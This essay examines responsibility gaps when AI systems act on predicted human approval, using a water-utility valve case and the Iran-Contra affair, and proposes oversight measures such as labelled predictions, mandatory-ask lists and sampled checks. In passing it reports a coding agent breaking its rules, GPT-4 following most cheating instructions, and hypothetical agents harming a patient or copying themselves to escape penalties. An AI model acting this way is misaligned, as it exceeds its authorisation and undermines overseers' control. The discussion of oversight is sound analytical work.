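Recording who set the threshold helps identify anyone who was careless, but sometimes nobody was. Suppose the developer trained its predictor on slow, well-informed reviews, tested it on valve closures and published its miss rate. The utility marked every customer it knew needed running water to stay alive, and let the system act alone only on valves that, according to its maps, supplied none of them. The engineer read every request she received. On the night of the leak, closing either the north valve or the south valve would have stopped it. The system correctly predicted that she would approve closing the north valve, and closed it. But an old pipe missing from every map fed the dialysis clinic from the north side, and a patient was harmed when the clinic lost its water.

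If the system had asked the engineer, she would have approved and the patient would have been no better off. But she would have made the decision and could have explained it. Because the system relied on a prediction instead, nobody can explain the decision, and the case seems to leave a responsibility gap.

### Two arguments for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name. The argument runs roughly as follows:

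1. We can justly hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose among alternatives.
2. The operator of an ordinary machine has this control, because the manual describes what the machine will do. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules as it runs, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do in a particular case.
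4. So nobody has enough control over it, and we can't justly hold anybody responsible.

In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that learns traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had adjusted itself to the building. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but treats that as a separate matter.

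Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a related argument about autonomous weapons:

1. A war can be just only if we can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths in it. We owe our enemies that much respect, and we owe their relatives an answer about who killed them and why.
2. If a weapon is truly autonomous, its actions come from its own ends, so we can't hold anyone else responsible for them.
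3. We can't hold the weapon responsible either, because we can't punish it.
4. So it is wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow, quoted in Danaher's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (2017), says we could insist that the commanding officer is responsible, but officers would then sometimes be entirely responsible for actions they had no control over. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible. A utility also has a hierarchy, but that helps only if someone in it made a relevant decision.

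Predicted approval strengthens Matthias's claim that the operator lacks control. An operator who can't predict a learning system can still stop it if it has to ask before it acts. Matthias considered such a check for a machine that diagnoses lung cancer, but rejected it because the machine was meant for places without an experienced pathologist. The water utility did have an engineer on duty, but the system predicted her approval instead of asking for it, so she had no chance to stop it. Knowing what she would approve helps her foresee what the system will do, but she would also have to foresee which situations will come up while she is asleep and what the model has learned from her.

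Prediction gives less support to the claim about the manufacturer, because a developer can know roughly how often its predictor will be wrong. Prediction also weakens Sparrow's second premise. Sparrow imagines a weapon that bombs surrendering soldiers, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding them would be too great a burden. It is much harder to argue that a system has ends of its own when it tries to do what the engineer would approve.

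Sparrow's first premise concerns war, but in civilian life people often accept that nobody is responsible for an accident. In another of Matthias's examples, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars, with a 20-minute signal delay, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. The hidden pipe could be bad luck of the same kind. But it would be more troubling if nobody were responsible because the utility had removed the person who would have been responsible.

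### A test for gaps

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, represent a decision as a tree. At each branching point, the agents' actions determine which branch the process follows, until it ends in one of two outcomes. They hold an agent responsible for the outcome if, at some point along the way, that agent had a strategy that would have guaranteed the other outcome whatever anyone else did.

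We can find these points by working backwards. Let $\text{win}_a(o)$ be the set of points from which agent $a$ can guarantee outcome $o$. It contains every end of the tree where the outcome is $o$. It also contains any earlier point at which $a$ has an action that can lead only to points already in the set. If the process ends in $o$, then $a$ is responsible when the path to that end includes a branching point $u$ with

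$$u \in \text{win}_a(\bar{o}),$$

where $\bar{o}$ is the other outcome.

An American Minuteman missile launches only if the president orders it and two officers turn their keys at the same moment. Any of the three can prevent a launch, so all three are responsible if it happens. But if the president decides against a retaliatory strike, nobody is responsible for the missile not being launched, because the president couldn't have guaranteed that both officers would turn their keys.

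When the system has to ask the engineer, the tree is very small:

```
engineer --- approves ---> north valve closes
         \-- refuses ----> north valve stays open
```

She is responsible if the valve closes, because she can keep it open by refusing. This doesn't mean she is at fault, since she would be just as responsible for a closure that was clearly right.

Now suppose she can choose beforehand whether to allow prediction:

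```
engineer --- requires requests ---> engineer ---- approves ---> closes
         |                                    \-- refuses ----> stays open
         |
         \-- allows prediction ---> predictor --- "yes" ------> closes

\-- "no" -------> stays open
```

Once the process reaches the predictor, she cannot keep the valve open. She is still responsible if it closes, but only because of her first choice, when she could have required requests and then refused this one.

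In the basic version of the example, the utility made that first choice. The engineer then had no move on the path, so she isn't responsible. Neither is the utility. It could have required requests, but the engineer might have approved this one, so the utility had no strategy that guaranteed an open valve. The developer could have kept its predictor off the market, but then the system would have had to ask the engineer, who again might have approved. Only the predictor could have guaranteed an open valve. If software can't be responsible for anything, prediction has created a responsibility gap that didn't exist when the system had to ask.

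This result depends on which options we include. Naumov and Tao describe a dean who could decide a question alone but passes it to a committee of three. No member can settle the vote alone, but the dean could have settled the matter, so the dean is responsible whatever the committee decides. If the utility could have barred the system from closing the north valve at all, the utility is responsible for the same reason.

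Even without that option, the utility bears another kind of responsibility. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives the example of a conference paper that nobody reviews because nobody assigned it to a reviewer. No reviewer is responsible for the missing review, but the chair has *second-order responsibility*, which is responsibility for the fact that no reviewer is responsible. The utility could not guarantee an open valve, but by requiring requests it could have guaranteed that a person would be responsible for closing it. A utility that switches prediction on is therefore responsible for leaving nobody responsible for the closure, even if it isn't responsible for the closure itself.

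So far the test has not included what people knew. In an example from Naumov and Tao, Bob has to draw one of two straws. He could have drawn the other one, but he couldn't tell them apart, so it would be odd to hold him responsible for the result. In such cases, Naumov and Tao also require that the agent know which strategy would work.

That requirement changes the result for the hidden pipe. Suppose the outcome in question is serious harm to someone, and that leaving both valves open would have flooded the substation. An engineer who has to choose a valve is then like Bob, because closing the south valve would spare the clinic but she can't know that. On this stricter test, nobody is responsible for the harm, whether or not the system asks her. The gap over the patient's injury therefore comes from the hidden pipe, while prediction adds a gap over who decided to close the north valve.

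### More people to answer than anyone can ask

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that the real difficulty with AI is too much responsibility, in the sense of answerability. Kiener holds that causing or contributing to a harm is enough to make people answerable for it if they had a duty to guard against harm of that type, even if they did nothing wrong.

The argument starts from Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would think him callous if he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. The child's parents can demand an answer from him, even if he can say only that he took care and couldn't have prevented it. Kiener explains this with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason still applies after we fail to do what it requires. Parents who can't take their children to the beach today should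 take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. Similarly, the driver failed to prevent a death he had a duty to guard against, and answering for it is part of the next best thing he can do.

The developer and the utility both meet Kiener's condition, because each contributed to the closure and had a duty to guard against cutting off people who can't do without water. Each owes the patient a full answer, even though the other owes one too. Kiener agrees with Zimmerman that a person's responsibility doesn't shrink when more people share it.

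Kiener's view and the formal test differ when each of several contributions would have been enough to cause the harm. Jiang and Naumov imagine two factories that each dump 20 kilograms of a pollutant into a river at the same time, although 15 kilograms is enough to kill the fish. Neither factory could have saved the fish just by not dumping its own share, so on the formal test neither is responsible. Kiener's view makes both fully responsible, which seems the better answer.

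The engineer whom nobody asked is in a different position. In one of Kiener's cases, a car speeds up because of its user's settings. If the settings hadn't done this, a fault in the developer's backup system would have. Only the user is answerable, because the backup never came into play. The engineer is like the developer. She would have approved the closure, but the system acted before she could, so she can truthfully say that she didn't do it. If she herself switched on prediction, though, she did contribute and is answerable along with the others.

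Having many responsible people also causes a problem. Programmers, testers, interface designers, safety consultants and executives may all have contributed to a harm, but nobody can make them all answer for it, and choosing a few seems arbitrary and unjust. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, add that when several agents are responsible, each may blame another in a "circle of blame". Kiener suggests that one of them could volunteer to answer for the harm. Critics object that nobody can create responsibility just by declaring it, but on Kiener's view the volunteer was already answerable, and the declaration only makes it fair to single that person out. The utility's chief executive could volunteer in this way the morning after the leak.

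Kiener argues that once people have a fair practice of answering to each other, it is unclear why they would also need blame to close the responsibility gap, unless the answers reveal a fault. That seems right for the hidden pipe, where nobody was to blame. The patient may still need money for medical care, but liability without fault can provide that.

### Setting the terms and answering for them

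Baum, Kiener and two colleagues (2026) have since applied this idea to AI agents in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. They point out that approving every action defeats the purpose of having an agent, so they want the person in charge, the principal, to do much of the oversight in advance. She writes down what the agent is for, what it may do, what it should consider and when it must return to her. Later she reviews what it did and revises these terms. Once she has set them, she has to answer for harm within the scope of her role, even if she was careful. They call this *strict moral answerability*.

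The main example is a secretary agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. Over a week it declines several meetings, each for a good reason, such as a slot already taken. But students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the meetings it declines are with students she supervises. She would never have wanted this, but she couldn't have seen it from any single refusal. The agent also forwards an unpublished manuscript half a dozen times, each time for a good reason, until confidential work has spread much too widely. Predicting her approval one message at a time would probably miss both problems, because she might well have approved every step.

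Who must answer for the neglected students depends on what went wrong. Baum and colleagues first consider a case in which a principal set reasonable terms and reviewed the agent's work conscientiously, but harm followed anyway. She owes the students an answer, which may justify or excuse what happened, but nobody should blame her.

A principal who left supervision out of the terms, or never looked at what the agent had declined, was negligent and has to answer too. She is open to blame unless she has a good excuse. If the terms were clear and she checked the results, but the software couldn't represent what she wrote or the agent didn't follow it, the failure is architectural and the company that provides the system has to answer. A principal and a provider can both be fully answerable for the same harm.

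The utility seems to be in the blameless principal's position, since it set careful terms that failed because of an unmapped pipe. But Baum and colleagues analyse a single person in charge, and say that extending their account to institutions would take further work. An institution can issue an explanation, but someone has to decide who will give it and whether that person knows enough to do so.

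Relying on predicted approval may itself be an architectural failure. Baum and colleagues require software to represent the principal's terms as reasons that people can read and dispute. They reject systems that hide those reasons behind an opaque target, even if the systems behave correctly in every case. A model fitted to the engineer's approvals has this defect. The patient can learn from its output that the engineer would have approved, but not why approval would have been right. Baum and colleagues recommend delaying the deployment of high-risk systems that can't meet their requirements.

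### Shoemaker's objection

The philosopher David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment. As Baum and colleagues present the objection, you can answer for a harm only if you had access to the reasons against causing it, including a chance to respond to them in the situation. You had no such chance if the harm was unforeseeable, and you have nothing to revise if your policies were already as good as they should have been.

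They borrow Kiener's reply that the lorry driver had no opportunity to respond at the moment of the accident but had earlier opportunities to take precautions, such as maintaining his brakes and driving slowly near houses. The reasons for those precautions are the same as the reasons against running over a child, so taking the precautions is a way of responding to those reasons. He therefore had the opportunity that Shoemaker requires.

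Shoemaker could accept this and still ask what the driver has left to answer for, since he used his earlier opportunity well. The reply removes an obstacle to strict answerability, but the case for it still depends on our sense that it would be callous of him to shrug off the death. That might show only that he should treat the parents with compassion. A more practical argument is that after most accidents nobody knows at first whether anyone was at fault, and people find out by demanding answers. If only those at fault had to answer, the utility could refuse to explain itself until someone else proved it negligent.

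### An overseer who did not choose the terms

According to the reply to Shoemaker, people are answerable because they had an earlier chance to take precautions. That reasoning applies to the utility, but it may not apply to an engineer whose employer put her on the night roster, bought the predictor and set its threshold. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that an employer may restrict what a principal can write, so that her terms partly repeat constraints she didn't write. If she couldn't write or change any of her terms, their argument gives no reason to hold her answerable for them.

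They also base answerability on roles, which can bring duties that the holder never individually agreed to. A surgeon has to guard against harm to a patient even if someone else drew up the day's list, but she can postpone an operation that looks dangerous. The engineer should answer for the powers her job actually gives her. If she can exempt a valve from prediction or report a worrying closure, the patient can ask how she used those powers. If the utility gave her only the title of overseer, it should answer in her place.

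Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that someone could agree beforehand to answer for a machine, even with no other link to what it does, in exchange for the prestige of an office. This could be fair to a director who is free to decline the post and can order the system off. It would be much less fair to a duty engineer who finds the clause in her job description and would lose her job if she refused to sign. The contract would make her a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system she has little control over.

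Investigators may still need to ask her what she knew about the north main. She can help as a witness without accepting that the closure was her action. Kiener distinguishes giving evidence about an action from answering for it.

### What blaming the system would achieve

If the utility chose first and couldn't bar the closure outright, only the predictor could have guaranteed an open valve. That doesn't show that the system deserves blame, and neither does people's readiness to blame AI systems in experiments.

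The best argument for blaming a machine is that it acted for its own reasons. Sparrow argues that autonomy and moral responsibility go together, so a machine that chose its own ends as people do would have a strong claim to both. The predictor is a poor candidate for blame because it estimates the engineer's view of closing the valve and has no view of its own. A wrong estimate therefore shows no ill will.

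The agent that acts on the prediction may be a better candidate for blame. Suppose it had an accurate map, worked out that closing the valve would endanger a dialysis patient, and closed it anyway because it predicted the engineer would approve. We would blame a human operator who did this, and wouldn't accept "she would have said yes" as an excuse. Anyone who thinks the agent is blameless has to point to something it lacks that the operator has, such as the capacity to care about the patient.

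Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, assumes that AI systems can't deserve blame, and asks what purpose blame serves. Philosophers have proposed that blame is a way to deter wrongdoing, teach people to notice moral reasons, seek remorse from wrongdoers, or protest against how they have treated someone. Developers can retrain a predictor or raise its threshold without resenting it. The coding agent at PocketOS readily confessed to breaking its rules, but a confession is weak evidence of remorse or of better behaviour next time. Protest may serve a purpose, mainly because the utility and the developer might hear it and change the system.

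Gogoshin concludes that AI doesn't make responsibility significantly worse, partly because blame was already a flawed practice. So we lose little by not blaming the predictor. The engineer's missing decision is more worrying, because asking her could have prevented some harms even if nobody ever blamed anyone.

### Making the system a legal person

A court could penalise an AI system without deciding whether it deserves blame. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies grant for practical reasons and can divide up as needed. On this view, an AI system could sign contracts and face penalties without having a vote, and without anyone first settling whether it is conscious. The work comes mostly from Google DeepMind, which develops such systems.

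Leibo and colleagues take maritime law as their model, in which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the harm it caused, because its owners may be far away or hidden behind shell companies. They are most concerned about an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it then harmed someone, a court could seize its funds or suspend its software. Such penalties could deter other agents, satisfy people's desire for justice, or remove or correct a faulty system. But an agent might escape the penalties by copying itself under a new name, much as a company can close and reopen to avoid its debts. Leibo and colleagues therefore want agents to have registered identities that they can't easily shed.

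The valve system has an owner and a developer, and the patient can find both. Leibo and colleagues argue that identifying an owner isn't always enough, because owners may say they neither controlled nor foresaw what the agent did. California's rule against blaming an AI's autonomy already limits that defence. Jiang and Naumov, whose formal test allows for artificial agents, say responsibility for what those agents do should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers for now.

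One part of the proposal could still help the patient. Roman slave owners could give a slave a separate fund to trade with, called a *peculium*, and the owner's liability stopped at the value of the fund. Leibo and colleagues suggest that AI agents could hold money or insurance to cover the damage they cause. The patient could then be paid before anyone had worked out who was at fault. But the Roman cap would be a serious drawback, because a patient whose care cost 5 million dollars would be 3 million short if the fund held only 2 million. It would be better if the fund paid first and the utility and the developer remained liable for the rest, which wouldn't require treating the system as a person.

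## Whether predicted approval launders accountability

A compensation fund could pay the dialysis patient without anyone explaining why the valve closed. The patient may still want an explanation, and the answer "the engineer would have approved" can prevent them from getting one. It sounds as if a person had considered the matter, so the patient may never ask who let the system act without consulting her. This can be a case of accountability laundering, which requires three conditions:

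1. One party made the decision, or nobody did.
2. Someone presents it as another party's judgment.
3. As a result, people don't question those who should answer for it.

The nearest published account is by Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*. They imagine a department chair who controls the curriculum and wants to abolish phlogiston studies without angering the colleagues who teach it. She hands the decision to a committee she knows will abolish it, and when those colleagues complain, she says the committee decided. Under their definition, she launders her agency because she is responsible for the curriculum, gives the committee a role in changing it, and implies that the committee is neutral, thereby obscuring her own role and failing to account for the result.

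A utility that shifts responsibility to its predictor fits this definition, because it gives the software a part in closing the valve and vouches for its accuracy. The definition fits less well when the utility shifts responsibility to the engineer, because the committee really did vote and the engineer did nothing. The three conditions are broader so that they cover her case. They also don't require intent to deceive, since careless record-keeping can have the same effect.

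Predicted approval doesn't always launder accountability. The utility might say, "Our software closed the valve because it predicted that the engineer would agree, and our operations director had allowed it to act on that prediction." This may be a poor justification, but the patient can learn from it whom to question.

### Who escapes and who gets the blame

Overseers can use predicted approval to avoid being asked for a decision. Suppose the operations director has the final say over risky closures but would rather not know about them, so she sets the system to act whenever it predicts she would approve. After the patient is harmed, she can truthfully say that she never approved the closure, and people treat it as the software's decision. But she chose the arrangement, perhaps because being asked would have forced her either to refuse or to approve the risk herself.

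The engineer faces the opposite danger, that others will hold her responsible for an approval she never gave. She then becomes a moral crumple zone, and nobody questions the utility that let the system act without her.

More subtly, the developer can admit that nobody asked the engineer but still say that the system "only reflected her preferences", as recorded in her profile. This presents the developer's decisions about what to predict as facts about her character. If another reasonable design would have predicted a refusal, her profile alone can't explain the closure, and the developer has to explain why it built the predictor as it did.

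### Iran–Contra

The best-documented case of someone acting on a predicted approval is a human one, the Iran-Contra affair. In 1985 and 1986, President Ronald Reagan's administration secretly sold weapons to Iran in the hope of freeing American hostages in Lebanon. Reagan also wanted to sustain the contras, a rebel force fighting the government of Nicaragua, but a law called the Boland Amendment cut off American military aid to them from October 1984 to October 1986.

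In early February 1986, Oliver North, a Marine officer on the National Security Council staff, suggested using profits from arms sales to Iran to fund the contras. The national security adviser, John Poindexter, approved immediately and gave him "broad general authority" to proceed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Iran-Contra Hearings*. North came to control about $4 million of these profits.

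In July 1987 Poindexter told the congressional committees investigating the Iran-Contra affair that he had been convinced Reagan "would approve if asked". He had made "a very deliberate decision not to ask", to insulate Reagan from the decision and let him deny knowledge of it if it leaked. Brown University has published this part of the testimony. The Senate committee's counsel, Arthur Liman, asked whether Reagan should have had the choice, since the scheme could do him so much damage. Poindexter said he hadn't thought of that at the time.

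If Reagan had actually approved the diversion, he would have been answerable for something Poindexter knew would be very controversial. By predicting Reagan's approval instead, Poindexter could treat the diversion as what the president wanted, while Reagan could still say he knew nothing about it.

Poindexter based his confidence on many conversations with Reagan, and on Reagan's support for donations to the contras from other countries and private citizens. He said the diversion implemented "a very clear policy". If this claim of inferred authorisation were right, he wouldn't have needed to predict anything. But the policy was narrower than he suggested. In another extract from Brown University, he agreed with Liman that Congress had let the administration seek only humanitarian aid from other countries, and only through the State Department. The money from Iran had no such limits. Poindexter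 said he couldn't recall the White House making much of the distinction, and maintained that the Boland Amendment had never applied to the National Security Council staff. Even so, Reagan might have answered differently if he had been reminded of those limits than if he had heard only that the contras had found more money.

North testified that he wrote perhaps five memos seeking Reagan's approval, and that he assumed the president had agreed whenever Poindexter told him to proceed, according to the transcript from Brown University. Poindexter had never said so. On about 21 November 1986, North asked him whether the president knew, and Poindexter said no. For some nine months, North had mistaken Poindexter's prediction of what Reagan would approve for Reagan's own decision, because nobody had labelled it as a prediction.

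### What Reagan would have said

Reagan's chief of staff, Howard Baker, told reporters that Reagan had said he would have stopped the diversion if he had known about it. Told of this, Poindexter still maintained that Reagan would have approved, according to Time's *The Admiral Takes the Hit*. In an address published by the Reagan Library (1987), Reagan accepted that Poindexter and North had believed they were doing what he would have wanted, but added, "I had the right, the obligation, to make my own decision." Poindexter had told Congress that the buck stopped with him, and Reagan replied that it stopped with the president.

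Poindexter's position changed when he faced a criminal trial in 1990. The Independent Counsel's *United States v. John M. Poindexter* recounts that he tried to persuade the jury that the president had approved his actions, including those that led to the charges. He was charged with obstructing Congress, lying to it and conspiring to do so, so this defence didn't flatly contradict his earlier testimony about the diversion. Still, he had accepted responsibility under a guarantee that prosecutors couldn't use his words against him, and he invoked Reagan's authority once he could go to prison. He didn't testify, but called Reagan, who said under oath that he would not have approved a diversion and that nobody had proved to him that there had been one.

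The jury convicted Poindexter of five felonies, and the judge sentenced him to six months in prison. An appeals court overturned the convictions in 1991, mainly because his protected testimony to Congress had tainted the trial. The sentencing judge had said that elected officials must make the important policy decisions and that appointed ones may not nullify them. On that reasoning, Reagan's approval would not have settled the matter either, because Congress had also made a decision. Similarly, the engineer can't waive the patient's claim.

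Lawrence Walsh, the independent counsel who investigated the affair, considered Reagan's role in a chapter of his report titled *President Reagan*. He found no direct evidence that Reagan had authorised the diversion or known about it, and concluded that Reagan's conduct fell well short of a crime that prosecutors could prove. But he found that Reagan had "created the conditions which made possible the crimes committed by others". Reagan had secretly departed from his announced policy on Iran and made plain that he wanted the contras kept together despite the ban. After bypassing Congress, he did not set up an effective system of accountability within his administration or monitor what he had authorised.

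These findings concern what Reagan did, so Walsh could criticise him for leaving his staff unsupervised without guessing what he would have said about the diversion if asked.

Poindexter's plan to protect Reagan worked only in part. The congressional committees never asked Reagan to testify, although other investigators questioned him several times. Time also reports that when the diversion was discovered, neither the attorney general nor Reagan's chief of staff asked Poindexter who had approved it.

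Nobody can now establish whether Poindexter's prediction was right. Reagan gave his answer after the scheme had become a scandal, when he had strong reason to deny that he would have approved it and Poindexter had strong reason to claim the opposite. Testing the prediction would require knowing what Reagan would have said in private in February 1986, when he could expect the scheme to stay secret. By 1992, when Walsh interviewed him, Reagan remembered little even of the main events.

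A more suspicious reading is that Reagan had known all along. Walsh doubted that he would have put up with repeated Iranian affronts during 1986 unless he knew that the sales were funding the contras. Only Poindexter could have given direct evidence, and North had destroyed the documents that might have settled the question. Liman wondered whether Poindexter was still protecting the president. If he was, his claim that Reagan "would have approved" concealed an approval that Reagan actually gave. A utility could do the same by logging an approval as "predicted" when the director had given it by phone.

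Software has one advantage over Poindexter because it can store its prediction before it acts, so nobody can invent one later. But the stored number only establishes what the system predicted. To check whether such predictions are right, someone has to ask the overseer before anyone knows how the action turned out.

### Who pays for a delegated decision

Poindexter wanted to protect Reagan from blame, and experiments suggest that delegating a decision can do that even when everyone knows about the delegation. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, had students in Zurich divide 20 points in groups of four. One player, the dictator, could give everyone 5 points. The dictator could also choose an unfair split, with 9 points each for the dictator and a second player and 1 each for two receivers. In some versions the dictator could hand the choice to the second player, who gained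 just as much from the unfair split, or to a computerised die that chose it 40% of the time. A receiver could then spend a point to take up to seven away from the others. The average punishment of the dictator after an unfair split was:

| | Dictator chose it | Dictator delegated and it resulted |
|---|---|---|
| Version with delegation to a person | 4.27 | 1.31 |
| Version with delegation to a die | 4.64 | 2.98 |

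Delegating to a person reduced the dictator's punishment by 69%, while delegating to a die reduced it by 36%. A second player who made the unfair choice lost 3.96 points on average. Dictators seem to have expected this, since 56% delegated to the second player when they could be punished, compared with 17% when they couldn't. When other students played ten rounds, the receivers didn't learn to punish delegators more, but the dictators learned to delegate more often, going from 53% of the time in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

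Bartling and Fischbacher suggest measuring each player's responsibility by how much their move raised the probability of the unfair outcome. Given how often players actually made each choice, the unfair split had a probability of about 39% at the start. Delegating raised it to 40%, and the second player's choice raised it to 100%. The delegating dictator therefore accounts for about 1 of the 61 points, or 2%, but received a quarter of the two players' combined punishment. Receivers still punished delegators much less than they punished dictators who chose the unfair split themselves.

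This was not laundering, because the second player really had decided and the receivers knew who had. But it suggests what a utility could gain by laundering. If people think the engineer decided to close the valve, they may treat the utility more leniently, as the receivers treated dictators who delegated to a person. If they think a machine decided, the utility may keep more of the blame. The utility could therefore benefit considerably from describing a prediction as the engineer's approval.

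### Instructions that leave the wrongdoing unsaid

Delegation can also change how people behave. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports on people who watched ten die rolls and earned a cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by lying. In the first study, 597 participants either reported the rolls themselves or had a program do it. Those who delegated instructed the program by writing a rule for each number, choosing a set of example reports to train it on, or turning a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

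About 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest. The share fell to about 75% with written rules, 50% with examples and 15% with the dial. A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, had almost the same results. The dial figure should be read with caution because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, but the main pattern also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the numbers reported. People could earn at most 60 cents, so the percentages may not apply to a utility.

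The comparison between interfaces is still useful because a manager who would never write "close valves without checking for clinics" might choose a setting called "fewer interruptions", or train the predictor on the engineers who approve requests fastest. Either choice could have much the same effect as the written order, and the manager could deny having wanted that effect. Köbis and colleagues advise against interfaces that make it easier for people to claim ignorance of how a machine will interpret their instructions. They also note that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people, though for a valve closure this depends on what the developer makes the system record.

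A human deputy might also refuse an instruction. In later experiments, human agents followed 42% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible on the die rolls, while the language model GPT-4 followed 93%, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may refuse more often. But an AI that only predicts what a careless manager would approve gives no independent opinion on whether the manager should approve it.

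### The tired click

A defender of prediction could say that asking the engineer launders accountability more than predicting her answer does. She might get a request at three in the morning and tap "approve" without reading it. Nobody would have weighed the leak against the clinic, yet the utility could produce a timestamped approval from a qualified person. All three conditions would hold, and the laundering would be hard to expose because the log would be accurate. An entry marked "predicted" would at least prompt people to ask who allowed the prediction.

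Iran–Contra includes something very like a tired person clicking "approve". Poindexter testified that in December 1985 Reagan had signed a document retroactively authorising the CIA's help with an earlier arms shipment. Reagan couldn't remember signing it. According to the Los Angeles Times, his spokesman said he might have signed it and that a president deals with an enormous number of documents. If Poindexter was right, the CIA had a real presidential signature, but the president couldn't explain why he had signed.

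This objection is correct about unread clicks. An honestly labelled prediction launders accountability less than a click that everyone pretends was a considered decision, and it is probably better for routine pressure adjustments. But this advantage comes from the label and has little to do with the prediction's accuracy. If the utility records a perfect prediction of her unread click as her approval, the record misleads people as much as the click would have.

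Asking her also gives her a chance to refuse. Even in Anthropic's test, where people approved most of the dangerous commands, about one tester in seven refused. If she did click, the patient can ask what was on her screen and why she didn't read it. For closures that could injure someone, the utility should therefore make requests rare and clear enough for her to read, rather than stop asking because of her fatigue.

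### Labelling predictions

In 1991 Congress tightened the rules on presidential approval of covert action, in what Conner's *Intelligence Oversight* calls the first significant remedial law on intelligence oversight in more than a decade. Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, a president must authorise covert action in writing. If there is no time to write an authorisation first, someone must record the decision as the president makes it and put it into a written authorisation within 48 hours. The authorisation can't cover anything that has already happened, so an aide who acts because they are certain the president would agree is acting without authorisation.

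A utility could adopt a similar rule for its records. Before the valve closes, the system would write "approval predicted; engineer not asked" and say whether anyone else had been told. If the engineer agrees the next morning, her approval goes into a new entry with its own date. The utility may still ratify the closure, but it shouldn't overwrite the record of the prediction.

The label has to stay with the decision when other people pass it on, since North misunderstood his instructions because they had no label. Someone outside the control room should also keep a copy of the log. The Independent Counsel found that in one week of November 1986, Poindexter deleted 5,012 computer messages and North deleted 736. Investigators recovered many of them only because the White House kept backup tapes. Labelling takes little effort and prevents a prediction from passing for a decision. But it doesn't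 keep the clinic's water running, and it won't help the patient if the utility keeps the log secret.

### Actions that always require asking

Requiring the system to ask before taking any action on a list means that a person actually decides on those actions. It also stops a director from arranging not to know about them, as long as she can't remove actions from the list herself.

The list should describe consequences. A rule to ask about anything that departs from existing policy would not have caught the diversion, because Poindexter thought he was carrying out existing policy. The U.S. Code takes the better approach in setting out which new steps in a covert operation the president must report to Congress. Its criteria include a significant risk of loss of life and significant spending.

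With a long list, the engineer would again approve requests out of fatigue. In an emergency, the system may only have time to phone her as it acts. That call wouldn't make the closure her decision, so the log should still record that the system predicted her approval.

### Asking about a sample

For everything else, the system could pick a small random share of the actions it was about to base on a prediction, and ask the engineer about those first. She shouldn't see the prediction, which might sway her. Her answers would be given judgments, and they would show how often the predictor is wrong. If she reviewed the actions afterwards, her judgments would be less reliable, because she would know how the actions turned out, as Reagan did.

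Small samples prove little, however. If the predictor is wrong about a share $q$ of the actions, the probability that $n$ random checks find no mistake is $(1-q)^n$. For this to be below 5%, the utility needs about

$$n \approx \frac{3}{q}$$

checks. Sixty checks without a disagreement are enough to conclude that the predictor is probably wrong less than 5% of the time, but getting that figure below 0.1% takes 3,000. A water network might make that many pressure adjustments in a few months, but it will never close that many valves that supply clinics. Sampling therefore suits frequent, minor actions, and the rare, dangerous ones belong on the list that always requires asking.

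If the engineer answers forty sampled requests, the utility may later say that she "reviewed the system" and blame her for the thousands of actions she never saw. The record should list which requests she answered, and she should be able to suspend prediction if the answers worry her.

### A named owner for the threshold

Someone chose how confident the system must be before it acts without asking. If the utility names that person in advance, the patient knows whom to question, even if the engineer was asleep and the predictor worked as designed.

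The owner should have to write down what they expect the threshold to do, for example "we expect about 17 dangerous actions a month to get through, and none on valves that supply a clinic". In the die-roll studies, people who had to spell out what the program should report were much more honest than those who turned a dial. A manager who has to write down the expected failures may also choose a different threshold. The developer should also name someone who can explain what the predictor estimates and which records it was trained on, since the utility's manager may know neither.

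A named owner can still be a scapegoat. North testified that William Casey, the director of the CIA, had told him he might have to be the "fall guy" if the operation became public. Time reports that Casey, on reflection, thought North might not be senior enough to be believed and suggested that Poindexter would have to share the role. A utility could likewise name a junior analyst as the owner. The owner therefore needs the power to change the threshold and to switch prediction off.
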